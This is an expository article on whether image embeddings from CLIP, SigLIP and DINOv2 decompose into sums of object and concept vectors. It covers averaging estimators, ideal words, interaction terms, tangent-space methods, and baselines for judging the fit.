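# Compositional structure of scene embeddings in vision-language and self-supervised image models

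## What it means for a scene embedding to be a sum of parts

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, a vector called the picture's embedding. Software for image search and classification works with the embedding in place of the picture. Pictures with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions, so the software can compare pictures by comparing their embeddings. One common version of the encoder CLIP outputs 512 numbers whether a photograph shows a single apple or a crowded kitchen, and its design reserves no block of those numbers for any particular object.

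Several objects therefore have to share one vector, and the simplest way to combine them is addition. The embedding of a picture with a red cube and a blue sphere might be, roughly, one vector for the red cube plus one for the blue sphere. The red cube's vector might itself be a vector for red plus a vector for cube. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) tested both ideas on several encoders. If the sums hold well enough, one can edit a scene's embedding by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. That would also explain why very simple classifiers can read objects out of an embedding.

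### Encoders with one output vector

OpenAI's CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, whose outputs lie in the same vector space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step uses a batch of N image-text pairs, which gives N × N possible pairings of an image with a text. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N real pairings and lowers that of the other N² − N (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023).

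Cosine similarity is the measure of agreement between two vectors a and b that takes only their directions into account:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The sum of two vectors therefore has the same cosine similarity to any other vector as their average does.

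*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) changes CLIP's training objective and keeps the rest of the design. Its model, SigLIP, classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or not, while CLIP compares the pairs in a batch with one another. *BiCLIP* (2026) gives SigLIP's score for each pair as the dot product of the two embeddings times a scale factor, plus a learned constant.

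DINOv2, from Meta, learns from images without captions. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a DINOv2 model with a billion parameters on a large curated collection of images, then distilled it into smaller models, which learn to reproduce its behaviour. CLIP's image encoder might pick up additive structure from the captions it has to match, because a caption such as "a red cube and a blue sphere" is already a list of parts. DINOv2 is a useful comparison because captions can't explain any such structure in its embeddings.

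To find out what an embedding contains, researchers often use a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, collect embeddings of many pictures, and train a linear classifier on them. The probe has a list of weights and a constant for each possible answer (red, blue, green and so on). To score an answer, it multiplies the weights with the embedding entry by entry, then adds up the products and the constant. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained a separate probe for each kind of object, so one probe predicts the colour of the cube and another the colour of the sphere. Uselis and colleagues use a single probe for all colours in the scene, and they count a picture with a red and a blue object as correct only if red and blue both score higher than every absent colour.

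A successful probe shows that some weighted sum of the embedding's entries separates red cubes from blue ones. The embedding could still be far from any sum of object vectors, because the probe can give zero weight to all the directions in which the two differ. Additivity therefore has to be tested separately.

### Concepts, objects and scenes

The vocabulary for those tests is narrower than everyday speech. A concept is a kind of property, such as colour or shape. A concept value is one setting of it, such as red. An object is one choice of value for every concept, so with two concepts the red cube is the pair (red, cube). A scene is an ordered list of objects, and the running example is the scene

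s = ((red, cube), (blue, sphere)).

An "object" here is a type of thing, so two red cubes in one picture are the same object listed twice. The scene s also omits any property that the chosen concepts do not cover, such as the size, material and floor position of a cube in a rendered picture. Many different pictures can therefore show the same scene, and a sum of object vectors built from colour and shape alone cannot account for the differences between them.

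Write f(x) for the embedding of a picture x that shows s, and u for the component vectors. Uselis and colleagues state their hypothesis in two levels. Level one concerns scenes:

f(x) ≈ u(red cube) + u(blue sphere)

Level two concerns objects:

u(red cube) ≈ u(red) + u(cube)

Level one requires the same vector u(red cube) to be used for every scene that contains a red cube, whatever object is beside it. Without this requirement, level one would be trivially true of any single picture, because any vector can be written as the sum of two others in infinitely many ways. Replacing the blue sphere with a green cylinder should therefore change the embedding by u(green cylinder) − u(blue sphere), whether the other object is a red cube or a yellow one. An encoder could easily violate this, for example by letting the larger object determine most of the embedding, or by responding to a relation between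 the two objects, such as matching colours.

Level two adds a demand of the same kind one floor down. The step from blue to red has to be the same for cubes as for spheres:

u(red cube) − u(blue cube) ≈ u(red sphere) − u(blue sphere)

An encoder can satisfy level one without satisfying level two. Suppose it assigns every object a random vector and outputs the sum of the vectors for the objects in the picture. Level one then holds exactly, but level two fails completely, because the red cube's vector is no more closely related to the red sphere's than to the blue sphere's. With eight colours and three shapes, knowing the vectors of 23 objects would not help to work out the 24th. Level one allows all 24 object vectors to be unrelated, whereas level two requires them to be built from 11 concept vectors. With eight values of one concept and twelve of another, level one allows 96 unrelated object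 vectors, and level two builds them from 20 concept vectors.

The reverse is also possible. Embeddings of single-object pictures might split neatly into colour plus shape, while the embedding of a two-object picture is not the sum of its objects' embeddings. The two levels cannot both hold exactly in any encoder that distinguishes the running example from a blue cube beside a red sphere, because both scenes would be sums of the same four concept vectors (this is the problem of binding). This is why the sums use ≈ signs. The practical questions are how much of the embedding each sum accounts for and what the remainder contains.

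### The test images

Testing whether the same vector can represent an object in every scene requires images of that object in many combinations, which photograph collections don't provide. Uselis and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, since they know of no real-world dataset with every combination. They mainly use three sets of artificial images.

CLEVR is a well-known family of computer-rendered scenes with simple solids on a plain background. The version in this study has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, which makes 24 objects and 576 two-object scenes. CLEVR-2D, which Uselis and colleagues made for the purpose, swaps the solids for flat squares, circles and triangles and keeps the rest of the structure, so it also has 576 scenes. Since 576 is 24 × 24, both sets contain every ordered pair of objects, including an object paired with its own double. In 240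 of the 576 scenes the two objects have a colour or a shape in common. (The name CLEVR does not fix these numbers. Koishigarina and colleagues, in their own two-object version, require two different shapes and ignore order, which leaves 192 combinations.)

The third set, PUG:SPARE, looks much more like photography. Each image shows two coloured animals in a realistic setting, rendered with the Unreal Engine, a program for making video games. The set is based on PUG:SPAR, one of the image collections in *PUG* (2023). In the PUG:SPAR images with two coloured or textured animals, the animal on the left is always blue or grass-covered and the one on the right is always red or stone, so a probe could predict an animal's colour from its position. Koishigarina and colleagues built PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut by varying colour independently of position.

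A caption in Uselis and colleagues' paper says PUG:SPARE has 12 colours and 8 animals, while Koishigarina and colleagues, who made the images, list 12 animals and 8 colours. The second version is surely right, because it comes with a full count of the combinations. Either way there are 96 objects, which would allow 96 × 96 = 9,216 ordered pairs, but Uselis and colleagues report 7,392 scenes, or 96 × 77. Each object has only 77 possible partners because the two objects must differ in both animal and colour, which leaves 11 animals and 7 colours to choose from. The dataset's description confirms that a red zebra may appear with a blue lion, but never with a red lion or a blue zebra. Koishigarina and colleagues count 3,696 combinations, half of 7,392, because they disregard order. With four backgrounds and three arrangements in depth, the full set has 88,704 images.

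PUG:SPARE, the most realistic of the three image sets, has no scenes in which the two objects share a property. These scenes are the difficult ones when Uselis and colleagues edit embeddings by exchanging objects, and only CLEVR and CLEVR-2D include them, so good results on PUG:SPARE come from the easier pairs, whose objects share no property.

### Earlier arithmetic with objects

The idea of adding and subtracting meanings comes from research on language. In the word vectors that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, the vector for Madrid, minus the one for Spain, plus the one for France, is close to the vector for Paris, although nobody designed the vectors to do this. Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022) based an image test on this arithmetic, the Compositional Object Algebra Test (*COAT*).

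Each test case has four CLEVR scenes. Scene B is scene A with some objects added, say two blue rubber cubes, and scene D is scene C with the same objects added in the same places. If scene embeddings are sums of object vectors, B's embedding differs from A's by the vectors of the two cubes, and D's differs from C's by exactly the same amount. Writing z for an embedding, it follows that

z(B) − z(A) + z(C) ≈ z(D),

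so the four points form a parallelogram. This is a consequence of level one that one can check without ever estimating an object vector.

Raw pixels can also pass this test, though, as long as the objects do not overlap. A picture is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, so subtracting picture A from picture B isolates the two cubes, and adding the result to C pastes them in. Xie and colleagues therefore selected 1,600 cases from 100,000 scenes by requiring that objects hide large parts of one another. Their score is 1 minus a ratio, which is the distance between the two sides of the formula divided by the average distance when a random image replaces D. A perfect parallelogram scores 100%, and one no better than chance scores 0. Raw pixels score 97.18% on scenes without overlap and 75.47% on the selected cases. On a looser version of the score, which requires only that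 the step from A to B be parallel to the step from C to D, they score 73.17% and 36.28%.

An encoder could also form good parallelograms by encoding only the number of objects. To rule this out, Xie and colleagues made decoys of D. One has an object missing or replaced, others have a single colour, shape, size or material changed, and one is the image that pixel arithmetic produces. A model gets a score only if the true D fits the formula better than the decoys significantly more than half the time.

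The models did badly. Slot Attention and IODINE, which give each object a separate vector called a "slot", should pass almost by construction, but they scored 48.55% and 47.52% on the hard scenes, far below the raw pixels. Slot Attention did badly partly because it often used two slots for one object. After Xie and colleagues removed the duplicates, and used the model's own image decoder to find and discard slots that contributed nothing to the picture, it scored 77.07%, slightly above the raw pixels. Two kinds of autoencoder (networks that compress a picture and reconstruct it) failed against the decoys, as did MoCo v2 on the strict version of the test. MoCo v2, a self-supervised encoder without slots, is the closest relative of DINOv2 in the group. On the looser version, it scored 14.05%, compared with 36.28% for the pixels.

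Xie and colleagues trained their networks only on CLEVR-style scenes, so these results are weak evidence about encoders trained on hundreds of millions of varied images. The concern about baselines applies equally to CLIP and DINOv2, because a good additive fit means little until we know how well an untrained encoder would do.

A year after COAT, Matthew Trager and colleagues represented single concept values as vectors, called "ideal words", whose sums approximate CLIP's embeddings of captions. Uselis and colleagues point out that this study and the later ones that extended the idea to images mostly dealt with one object at a time. Their own hypothesis represents several objects, each with several properties, in one sum.

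## Estimating object and concept vectors by averaging

An encoder doesn't output a separate vector for each object in a picture, such as a red cube, so researchers have to estimate it from many embeddings, usually by averaging. If they average the embeddings of all scenes that contain a red cube, the cube's contribution remains, while the contributions of the other objects largely cancel because those objects change from scene to scene.

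The cancelling only works if one first centres the embeddings by subtracting their mean from each. In a set like CLEVR, the mean contains whatever the shared background, camera and lighting style contribute. A component's vector is then the average of the centred embeddings of all scenes that contain it. Adding the vectors of a scene's components to the mean approximates the scene's embedding.

A small example has four single-object pictures and embeddings of only two numbers:

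| | cube | sphere | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (3, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 2) |
| blue | (1, 1) | (1, 5) | (1, 3) |
| average | (2, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, 2.5) |

The mean of all four is (2, 2.5). Subtracting it from the averages gives (1, −0.5) for red, (−1, 0.5) for blue, (0, −1.5) for cube and (0, 1.5) for sphere. The approximation of the red sphere is then

(2, 2.5) + (1, −0.5) + (0, 1.5) = (3, 3.5),

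while its actual embedding is (3, 3), which leaves a residual of (0, −0.5). The blue cube has the same residual, and the red cube and the blue sphere have (0, 0.5). The first coordinate fits perfectly because it depends only on colour. In the second coordinate, going from cube to sphere adds 2 if the object is red and 4 if it is blue, and the approximation has to use 3 for both.

### When the sum is exact

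Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, define the property that this example narrowly misses. Take a set of concepts and an embedding u(z) for every combination z = (z₁, …, z_k) of their values. The embeddings are decomposable if there is one vector for each concept value such that

u(z) = u(z₁) + … + u(z_k)

for all combinations at once. They prove that this holds exactly when the difference between two embeddings never depends on the parts that the two combinations share, which is what level two demands of objects. In the example, red sphere minus red cube is (0, 2), but blue sphere minus blue cube is (0, 4).

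If each embedding is a sum of part vectors, the vectors of shared parts cancel when we subtract one embedding from another, so the difference doesn't depend on them. Conversely, if differences don't depend on shared parts, then changing one part adds the same vector whatever the other parts are. We can get from any starting combination to any other by changing one part at a time, so the embedding of the final combination is the starting embedding plus one fixed vector per changed part, which is a sum of the required kind.

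Even when embeddings are decomposable, the vectors in the sum are not unique. One could add (10, 0) to both colour vectors and subtract it from both shape vectors, and every sum would stay the same. A vector for "red" therefore means nothing until one fixes a reference point. Trager and colleagues fix it by separating out the mean u₀ and requiring the vectors for the values of each concept to add up to zero:

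u(z) = u₀ + u(z₁) + … + u(z_k)

Only one set of vectors satisfies this, and they call its members "ideal words". Each ideal word depends on the alternatives in the set. In the example, the vector for red is the exact opposite of the vector for blue because there are no other colours. Adding green pictures would change the vector for red.

Decomposable embeddings also span few dimensions. The maximum is 1 plus, for each concept, the number of its values minus 1. The 24 objects of CLEVR, with eight colours and three shapes, would span at most 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 dimensions, whereas 24 unrelated 512-dimensional vectors would normally span 24. Unrelated vectors would almost never be exactly decomposable, so even approximate decomposability in a real encoder needs explaining.

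### Why averages give the best fit

When no exact sum exists, one can look for the sum with the smallest total squared error. Write m for the mean, a for the colour vectors and b for the shape vectors, both adding up to zero. The quantity to minimise is

Σ ‖u(colour, shape) − m − a(colour) − b(shape)‖²

over all combinations. Setting the derivative with respect to a(red) to zero gives

Σ over shapes [u(red, shape) − m − a(red) − b(shape)] = 0.

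If red occurs once with every shape, the b terms in this equation add up to zero, so a(red) equals the average embedding of the red objects minus the mean. Averaging therefore gives the least-squares solution on a complete grid, where every combination occurs equally often.

Trager and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which concept values can have different weights and the weight of a combination is the product of the weights of its values. The weights help when a combination has a meaning of its own. They estimated ideal words from captions, and a caption encoder may take "green house" to mean a greenhouse. Lowering the weight of "house" reduces that caption's influence on the vector for "green".

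Averaging over even a few objects helps a good deal. Trager and colleagues computed ideal words from captions with five colours and four objects, then gave the sum of the ideal words for green and house to the image generator Stable Diffusion. It produced pictures of houses painted green, whereas with the ordinary caption, the word "house" affected the meaning of "green". They used the text encoder's output before its final layer, which is the form the generator needs. The ideal word for green is the average effect of writing "green" in front of the objects in the set, so it differs from the embedding of the word "green" alone.

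### Four ways to average scenes

When a scene has two objects, there are more ways to choose what to average. Uselis and colleagues use four estimators, and the right-hand column below shows the number of object combinations averaged into each vector in CLEVR.

| Estimator | Scenes it averages | Combinations in CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| AVG | all scenes that contain the object | 47 |
| AVG+POS | scenes with the object in a given position | 24 |
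| SINGLE-OBJ | scenes that contain only the object | 1 |
| CONCEPT | scenes in which at least one object has the concept value | 135 for a colour, 320 for a shape |

AVG+POS is the variant that corresponds directly to the least-squares argument. Treating the first and second objects as two concepts with 24 values each makes the 576 scenes a complete 24 × 24 grid. An object's position is its place in the list that describes the scene, which is the order of mention in a caption and presumably left or right in a picture. AVG+POS gives the red cube one vector for each position, so the two vectors can differ if the encoder represents a red cube on the left differently from one on the right.

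AVG has only one vector per object, so it gives the same sum to a scene and its mirror image, such as "red cube, blue sphere" and "blue sphere, red cube". The 576 scenes of CLEVR therefore get only 300 different sums. AVG+POS has twice as many vectors and gives the least-squares solution on a complete grid, so it must fit the scenes in CLEVR at least as well as AVG does, and only the size of any improvement is informative. A large improvement would count against the strict version of level one, in which a red cube contributes the same vector wherever it stands.

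The averages that ignore position also come out slightly too short, even on a complete grid. For example, five ordered pairs of shapes include a cube, and of their ten places, cubes fill six and spheres and cylinders fill two each. Because the three shape vectors add up to zero, the two sphere vectors and two cylinder vectors cancel two of the cube vectors. The remaining four cube vectors are averaged over five pairs, so CONCEPT gives only 4/5 of the true shape vector even if the embeddings are perfectly additive. The same calculation gives 14/15 for the eight colours and 46/47 for AVG with 24 objects, the last of which is a negligible shortening.

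SINGLE-OBJ takes its vectors from different pictures than the ones they are meant to explain, so a vector that works in both has passed a stricter test than one averaged from the two-object scenes. But an object may contribute less to a two-object scene than its embedding from a single-object picture suggests. In a projection of CLIP embeddings to two dimensions, Uselis and colleagues found that two-object scenes lie roughly on the line between the embeddings of their two objects shown alone, and a point between two vectors is closer to their average than to their sum. Uselis and colleagues give no single-object results for PUG:SPARE, where all images have two animals.

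### Counting the mean twice

As written, the formulas for all four estimators are plain averages with no centring step, so the sum of two estimates includes the mean twice. In the small example, the uncentred average of the red objects is (3, 2) and that of the cubes is (2, 1). Their sum is (5, 3), far from the actual red cube at (3, 1). Subtracting the mean, (2, 2.5), once gives (3, 0.5), the same approximation as before. A sum of four concept vectors for a two-object scene would include the mean four times.

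How much this matters depends on how the vectors are used. It makes no difference when swapping objects, because the mean cancels in u(green cylinder) − u(blue sphere). It also does no harm when subtracting components from all embeddings and training a new linear probe on what remains, because the probe's constant term can offset a shift that is the same for every scene.

An extra copy of the mean embedding in every sum would greatly lower R², the share of the variance among embeddings that the sums reproduce. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and their average cosine similarity is 0.8. The squared length of the mean is then 0.8 and the variance is 0.2, so even a perfectly additive encoder would have an R² of 1 − 0.8/0.2 = −3. Uselis and colleagues report values well above zero for CLIP and DINOv2, so they almost certainly centred the embeddings before computing R², although their formulas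 don't show it.

### Missing combinations

The argument for averages assumes a complete grid. Without the blue sphere in the small example, the average of the spheres becomes (3, 3), because only the red sphere is left. The average of the cubes is still (2, 1). The step from cube to sphere now appears to be (1, 2). Shape had no effect on the first coordinate in any of the four pictures, so the 1 comes from colour, and the vector for "sphere" now includes part of the difference between red and blue.

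PUG:SPARE, which has eight colours and twelve animals by Koishigarina and colleagues' count, has gaps of a more regular kind. The 77 partners of a red zebra combine each of the seven other colours with each of the eleven other animals. Because the centred colour vectors add up to zero, the average colour vector of the partners is −1/7 of the vector for red. In the same way, their average animal vector is −1/11 of the vector for zebra. If both levels of the hypothesis held exactly, averaging over the 77 scenes would give

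6/7 u(red) + 10/11 u(zebra)

where the correct answer is u(red) + u(zebra). The remedy is to estimate all vectors together by linear regression, which solves the least-squares equations without assuming that the other terms cancel. For PUG:SPARE the distortion is modest, and it makes the averages fit somewhat worse than the best additive vectors would.

Photograph collections have much larger gaps, because some combinations are common and others never occur. If nearly all the sliced things in a collection are bread, the average for "sliced" will mostly represent bread.

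### Residuals as interactions

The residuals in the small example follow a pattern, with (0, 0.5) for the red cube and the blue sphere and (0, −0.5) for the other two. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, describe such residuals with a tool from statistics. Any set of embeddings on a complete grid, additive or not, splits in exactly one way into a mean, a term for each concept, a term for each pair of concepts, and so on up to a term for all concepts together. For colour and shape this gives

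u(red cube) = mean + colour term + shape term + interaction term.

The colour and shape terms are the centred averages from before. The interaction term is what remains of the embedding once they and the mean are gone. For four pictures it works out as

¼ [u(red cube) − u(red sphere) − u(blue cube) + u(blue sphere)],

which is (0, 0.5) in the example. The bracket is zero exactly when the four embeddings form a parallelogram, so the parallelogram test of Xie and colleagues checks whether an interaction vanishes.

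With more concepts, inclusion-exclusion gives each term from averages. For example, the term for colour, shape and size together is the embedding minus the averages for each pair of values, plus the averages for each single value, minus the mean.

The two levels of Uselis and colleagues' hypothesis differ in which terms they include. A two-object scene has four concepts (the colour and shape of each object), which gives 16 terms. Level two includes five of them, the mean and one term for each concept. Level one adds the interaction between colour and shape within each object, which makes seven. The other nine terms all involve properties of both objects, for example whether their colours match, and neither level can represent them. Together, these nine terms form the interaction between the first and second object. With 24 possible objects, this interaction has 23 × 23 = 529 of the 576 degrees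 of freedom in each coordinate, so embeddings without structure would consist mostly of interaction.

In text encoders, the interaction also has a probabilistic meaning. CLIP's training objective treats the exponential of the dot product as proportional to the probability that a caption and an image belong together. If the embedding of "green house" is the sum of a vector for green and a vector for house, the exponential turns this sum into a product, so the caption's probability for a given image is a product of one factor for green and one for house. Trager and colleagues proved in 2023 that, if the image embeddings span the whole space, the embeddings of a set of captions are decomposable exactly when colour and object are statistically independent given any image. Their 2024 paper extends this to the individual interaction terms. They computed the interaction for 49 word pairs in a sentence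 encoder and, as expected, found the largest values for pairs with a strong meaning of their own.

The theorem describes a model after training, and some additive structure is there earlier. Trager and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network that CLIP and DINOv2 also use. A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words in a text encoder and small square patches of the picture in an image encoder. Their network saw two tokens, each with ten possible values, and had to predict a third. They compared three versions of the task:

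- The two tokens were independent of each other given the third. The embeddings were roughly additive before training and stayed that way.
- The data had the same independent factors, but a random relabelling of the pairs meant that the factors no longer corresponded to single tokens. The untrained network showed no additive structure in these factors, and training produced it.
- The data had no independent factors. The embeddings were roughly additive in the tokens at first, and training destroyed the structure.

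So additivity can arise without learning when each part has its own tokens, and a good additive fit is then no evidence of learning. This is the case for captions, where "red" and "cube" are separate words. (Trager and colleagues' 2023 paper also plots embeddings of "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which share no words, and these form roughly parallel edges too.) In images, it probably applies more to objects than to their attributes. Two objects that stand apart cover different patches, so an untrained image encoder might already be partly additive over objects. The colour and shape of one object are in the same patches, which is closer to the relabelled version of the task. This is only an analogy, since the experiment used a small network on artificial sequences, but it is a good reason to measure untrained image encoders too.

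### Adding vectors on a sphere

Software that uses CLIP usually scales every embedding to length 1, because cosine similarity ignores length. The embeddings then lie on the surface of a sphere, but their averages and sums generally do not. For example, the average of two unit vectors at right angles has length 0.71. *Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) adapts the averaging method to the sphere. *Compositionality with Primitives* (Vaish, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) writes out the steps of this version and extends it to other encoders.

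Vaish and colleagues begin with a mean μ that lies on the sphere, the point with the smallest total squared distance to all embeddings, measured along the surface. This point has no closed formula, so they approximate it iteratively. According to *AREA* (2026), which applies the same geometry to CLIP, scaling the ordinary average to length 1 also gives a very close approximation if the embeddings are concentrated in a small region.

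The next step is to flatten the sphere around μ. The tangent space is the flat space that touches the sphere at μ, like a sheet of card held against a ball. The logarithmic map sends each embedding u to a vector t in this space:

t = arccos(μ · u) × [u − (μ · u)μ] / ‖u − (μ · u)μ‖

The arccos is the angle between μ and u, and the rest of the formula is a direction of length 1. So t points from μ towards u and is as long as the path between them on the surface. In the tangent space one can average and add as usual. The vector v(c) of a concept value c is the weighted average of t over all images that have it. To combine red and cube, one sets t = v(red) + v(cube) and returns to the sphere with the exponential map:

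cos(‖t‖) μ + sin(‖t‖) t / ‖t‖

The result always has length 1. In a flat space the two maps reduce to u − μ and μ + t, so the method becomes the ordinary one of centring, averaging and adding back the mean. Vaish and colleagues treat DINOv2's embedding space as flat.

The correction is small for embeddings near the mean. If an embedding is 20 degrees away from μ, the logarithmic map gives a vector of length 0.349, and dropping the part of u that points along μ gives one of length 0.342. At 60 degrees, the lengths are 1.047 and 0.866. Curvature should therefore matter less for CLEVR, where all the pictures look much alike, than for a varied collection of photographs. Berasi and colleagues report that their method classifies combinations better than its flat counterpart.

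Some photographs are also poor examples of their labels, and *Not Only Text* names noise and gaps in the data as the two main difficulties with images. Berasi and colleagues reduce the effect of noise by weighting each image in proportion to exp(τ s), where s is its similarity to the caption for its label, such as "a photo of a red cube", and τ sets how strongly the weights favour good matches. This requires a text encoder that matches the image encoder, which CLIP has but DINOv2 by itself lacks. The weights also do little about gaps. If the only spheres in a collection are red, the average for "sphere" will contain red in the tangent space as well.

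## Measuring the fit against random baselines

Averaging produces a vector for every object whether or not an encoder's embeddings are additive. Testing additivity requires adding the vectors back together and comparing the sums with the real embeddings. Uselis and colleagues do this using R², retrieval and probing. The scores need a baseline because even an untrained network gets an R² of about 0.5 on some scenes.

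### What the three measures count

With f̄ for the mean embedding and u for the centred object vectors, the share of variance that the sums reproduce is

R² = 1 − Σ ‖f(x) − f̄ − u(o₁) − u(o₂)‖² / Σ ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

where picture x shows the objects o₁ and o₂, and both sums run over all scenes. R² is 1 if every sum is exact. It is 0 if the sums are no better than using the mean embedding for every scene, and negative if they are worse.

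In the earlier example with a red and a blue cube and a red and a blue sphere, the squared distances from the mean are 3.25, 1.25, 3.25 and 7.25, which makes 15. Each of the four residuals has a squared length of 0.25, so the errors add up to 1 and

R² = 1 − 1/15 ≈ 0.93.

The total of 15 consists of 5 for colour, 9 for shape and 1 for the interaction between them. Sums without any colour vectors would therefore still have an R² of 9/15 = 0.6, and the more shape dominated the embeddings, the less a complete failure on colour would lower R². R² can also understate the fit, because it counts every difference between pictures as something to explain, including differences in lighting or floor position that the object labels don't cover.

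The retrieval test measures whether a sum is close enough to its scene's embedding to identify the scene. For each scene, Uselis and colleagues find the real embedding with the highest cosine similarity to the sum and count the result as correct if that embedding belongs to the same ordered pair of objects. With vectors that ignore position, retrieval cannot be correct for both a scene and its mirror image, which is probably why Uselis and colleagues report retrieval from these sums only for position-specific vectors.

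Retrieval depends on the other scenes as much as on the sum. It can succeed with a poor sum if all the wrong scenes are even further away, or fail with a good sum if the scenes are crowded together. Retrieval scores can therefore rank models differently from R². On PUG:SPARE, for instance, DINOv2 has a slightly higher R² than CLIP but a lower retrieval score. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so in the small example it does not distinguish the red sphere at (3, 3) from the blue cube at (1, 1) unless the embeddings are centred first.

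The probing test applies a linear probe to the sums and checks whether both objects in the scene score higher than every absent object. This only tests the directions that the probe uses. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) includes three constructed sets of three-dimensional embeddings. Linear classifiers read two concepts from these sets without error, yet the R² of additive sums ranges from 0.32 to 0.83. The sums may also be easier to classify than the real embeddings, because they consist of averages for the correct labels and most of the other variation has cancelled out.

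### Guessing and random vectors

The weakest baseline is guessing. For captions, Uselis and colleagues give the chance of success as 1 in 160,000 for retrieval and 1 in 400 for probing. These numbers fit a set with 400 objects and all their ordered pairs, but the description of the captions (10,000 with two objects and 100 with one) fits a set with 100 objects. The 1 in 400 is also only the chance of naming one object correctly. With 400 objects, a probe with random scores has a 1 in 79,800 chance of ranking both objects of a scene above the other 398. These discrepancies don't affect the conclusions, since even untrained networks score far higher than any of these rates. Scoring above chance shows that the sums contain some information about the scene, but doesn't show where that information comes from.

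Random vectors are a better test of R², because they show how much of the fit comes from the flexibility of the method. Suppose every scene gets an independent random vector as its embedding. There is nothing to find, but the averages still adapt to whatever accidental patterns exist. Random vectors spread their variance evenly over all degrees of freedom, so the R² to expect is roughly

(number of free parameters) / (number of scenes − 1),

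where the mean doesn't count as a parameter. PUG:SPARE has 96 object vectors, of which 95 are free after centring, and 7,392 scenes. This gives 95/7,391 ≈ 0.013, and Uselis and colleagues report 0.01. With separate vectors for the two positions the number of parameters doubles, and the expected R² rises to 0.026. CLEVR has fewer scenes per object, so its values are higher, at 23/575 = 0.04 without position and 46/575 = 0.08 with it.

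These floors are low enough to ignore when R² is around 0.8, but small sets have higher floors. In the four-picture example, colour and shape use two of the three degrees of freedom, so random vectors would reach an R² of 2/3 on average, which makes the 0.93 much less impressive. The floor also matters when one fits concept vectors to the 96 object vectors of PUG:SPARE instead of to the scenes. One concept has eight values and the other has twelve, so there are 7 + 11 = 18 free parameters and the floor is 18/95 ≈ 0.19. Uselis and colleagues report only 0.01 for random vectors here too, so they probably calculated it differently.

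### Testing on scenes outside the fit

The random-vector baseline is above zero because the vectors are estimated from the same scenes they are then used to predict. To avoid this, one can leave out a scene, estimate the vectors from the rest, and then predict the scene left out.

In the small example, this changes the result completely. Without the red sphere, the best additive prediction for it is red cube + blue sphere − blue cube, or

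(3, 1) + (1, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 5).

The actual embedding is (3, 3), so the error is 2, compared with a residual of 0.5 when the red sphere was included in the fit. The other three pictures also have errors of 2, so the squared errors add up to 16. This is more than the original variation of 15, so R² falls from 0.93 to −0.07.

On a complete grid, leaving a scene out of the fit multiplies its residual by 1/(1 − p/N), where N is the number of scenes and p is the number of free parameters, now including the mean. The factor is 4 in the example, where p = 3 and N = 4. For CLEVR with position-specific vectors, it is 1/(1 − 47/576) ≈ 1.09, which would lower an R² of 0.80 to 0.76. The formulas of Uselis and colleagues average over all scenes that contain an object, including the scene under test, but this makes little difference to R².

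Including a scene's own embedding in the averages may make a large difference to retrieval. The sum for a CLEVR scene combines two averages over 24 scenes each, and only the scene itself belongs to both groups, so its embedding has twice the weight of any other. Random vectors with 512 entries are nearly at right angles to one another. By a rough calculation, the extra weight alone would therefore make the correct scene the nearest neighbour about 85% of the time, even though R² is only 0.08. On PUG:SPARE, where each average covers 77 scenes and there are many more wrong answers, the figure is about 20%. Real embeddings are much more alike than random vectors, which should weaken the effect, but nobody has reported how much of it remains. The chance rate of 1 in 7,392 is still too low a baseline for this version of the test.

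Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested whether the embedding of a combination of concepts can be predicted from those of other combinations. They used 2,458 sentences from a collection of dialogues, each labelled with three or four concepts, such as location, theatre name and film genre. The labels cover 47 concepts in 90 combinations. Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each combination, left out one average, and estimated a vector for every concept from the other 89 by least squares. They predicted the missing average by summing its concept vectors, then scored the prediction by squared error, by cosine similarity to the true average, and by whether the true average was among the five nearest of the 90. A random guess would pass this last test 5.6% of the time.

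The sums passed in 59% of cases for the sentence encoder SBERT, 57% for an embedding model from OpenAI and 52% for Llama 2, a language model from Meta. These scores are easier to interpret than those for scenes, because the vectors were estimated without the embedding that the sum is supposed to match. However, the scores are for sentences, not pictures, and Uselis and colleagues describe no comparable test for scene embeddings.

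### Permuted labels

Guo and colleagues also tested how well their method would do if the labels were meaningless. They shuffled the rows of the label table 100 times, so that each average embedding got the concepts of some other combination, and repeated the whole procedure after each shuffle. This baseline has an advantage over random vectors because it keeps the real embeddings, including how similar they are to one another.

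With shuffled labels, retrieval fell to between 4.0% and 4.7%, about the level of a guess. Cosine similarity fell much less:

| Encoder | Cosine, real labels | Cosine, shuffled labels | Retrieval, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% |

Llama 2 has the highest cosine similarity and the lowest retrieval score. Its embeddings all point in similar directions, so even a prediction made from the wrong labels has a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the true embedding. Without this baseline, a value of 0.94 can look like an excellent fit.

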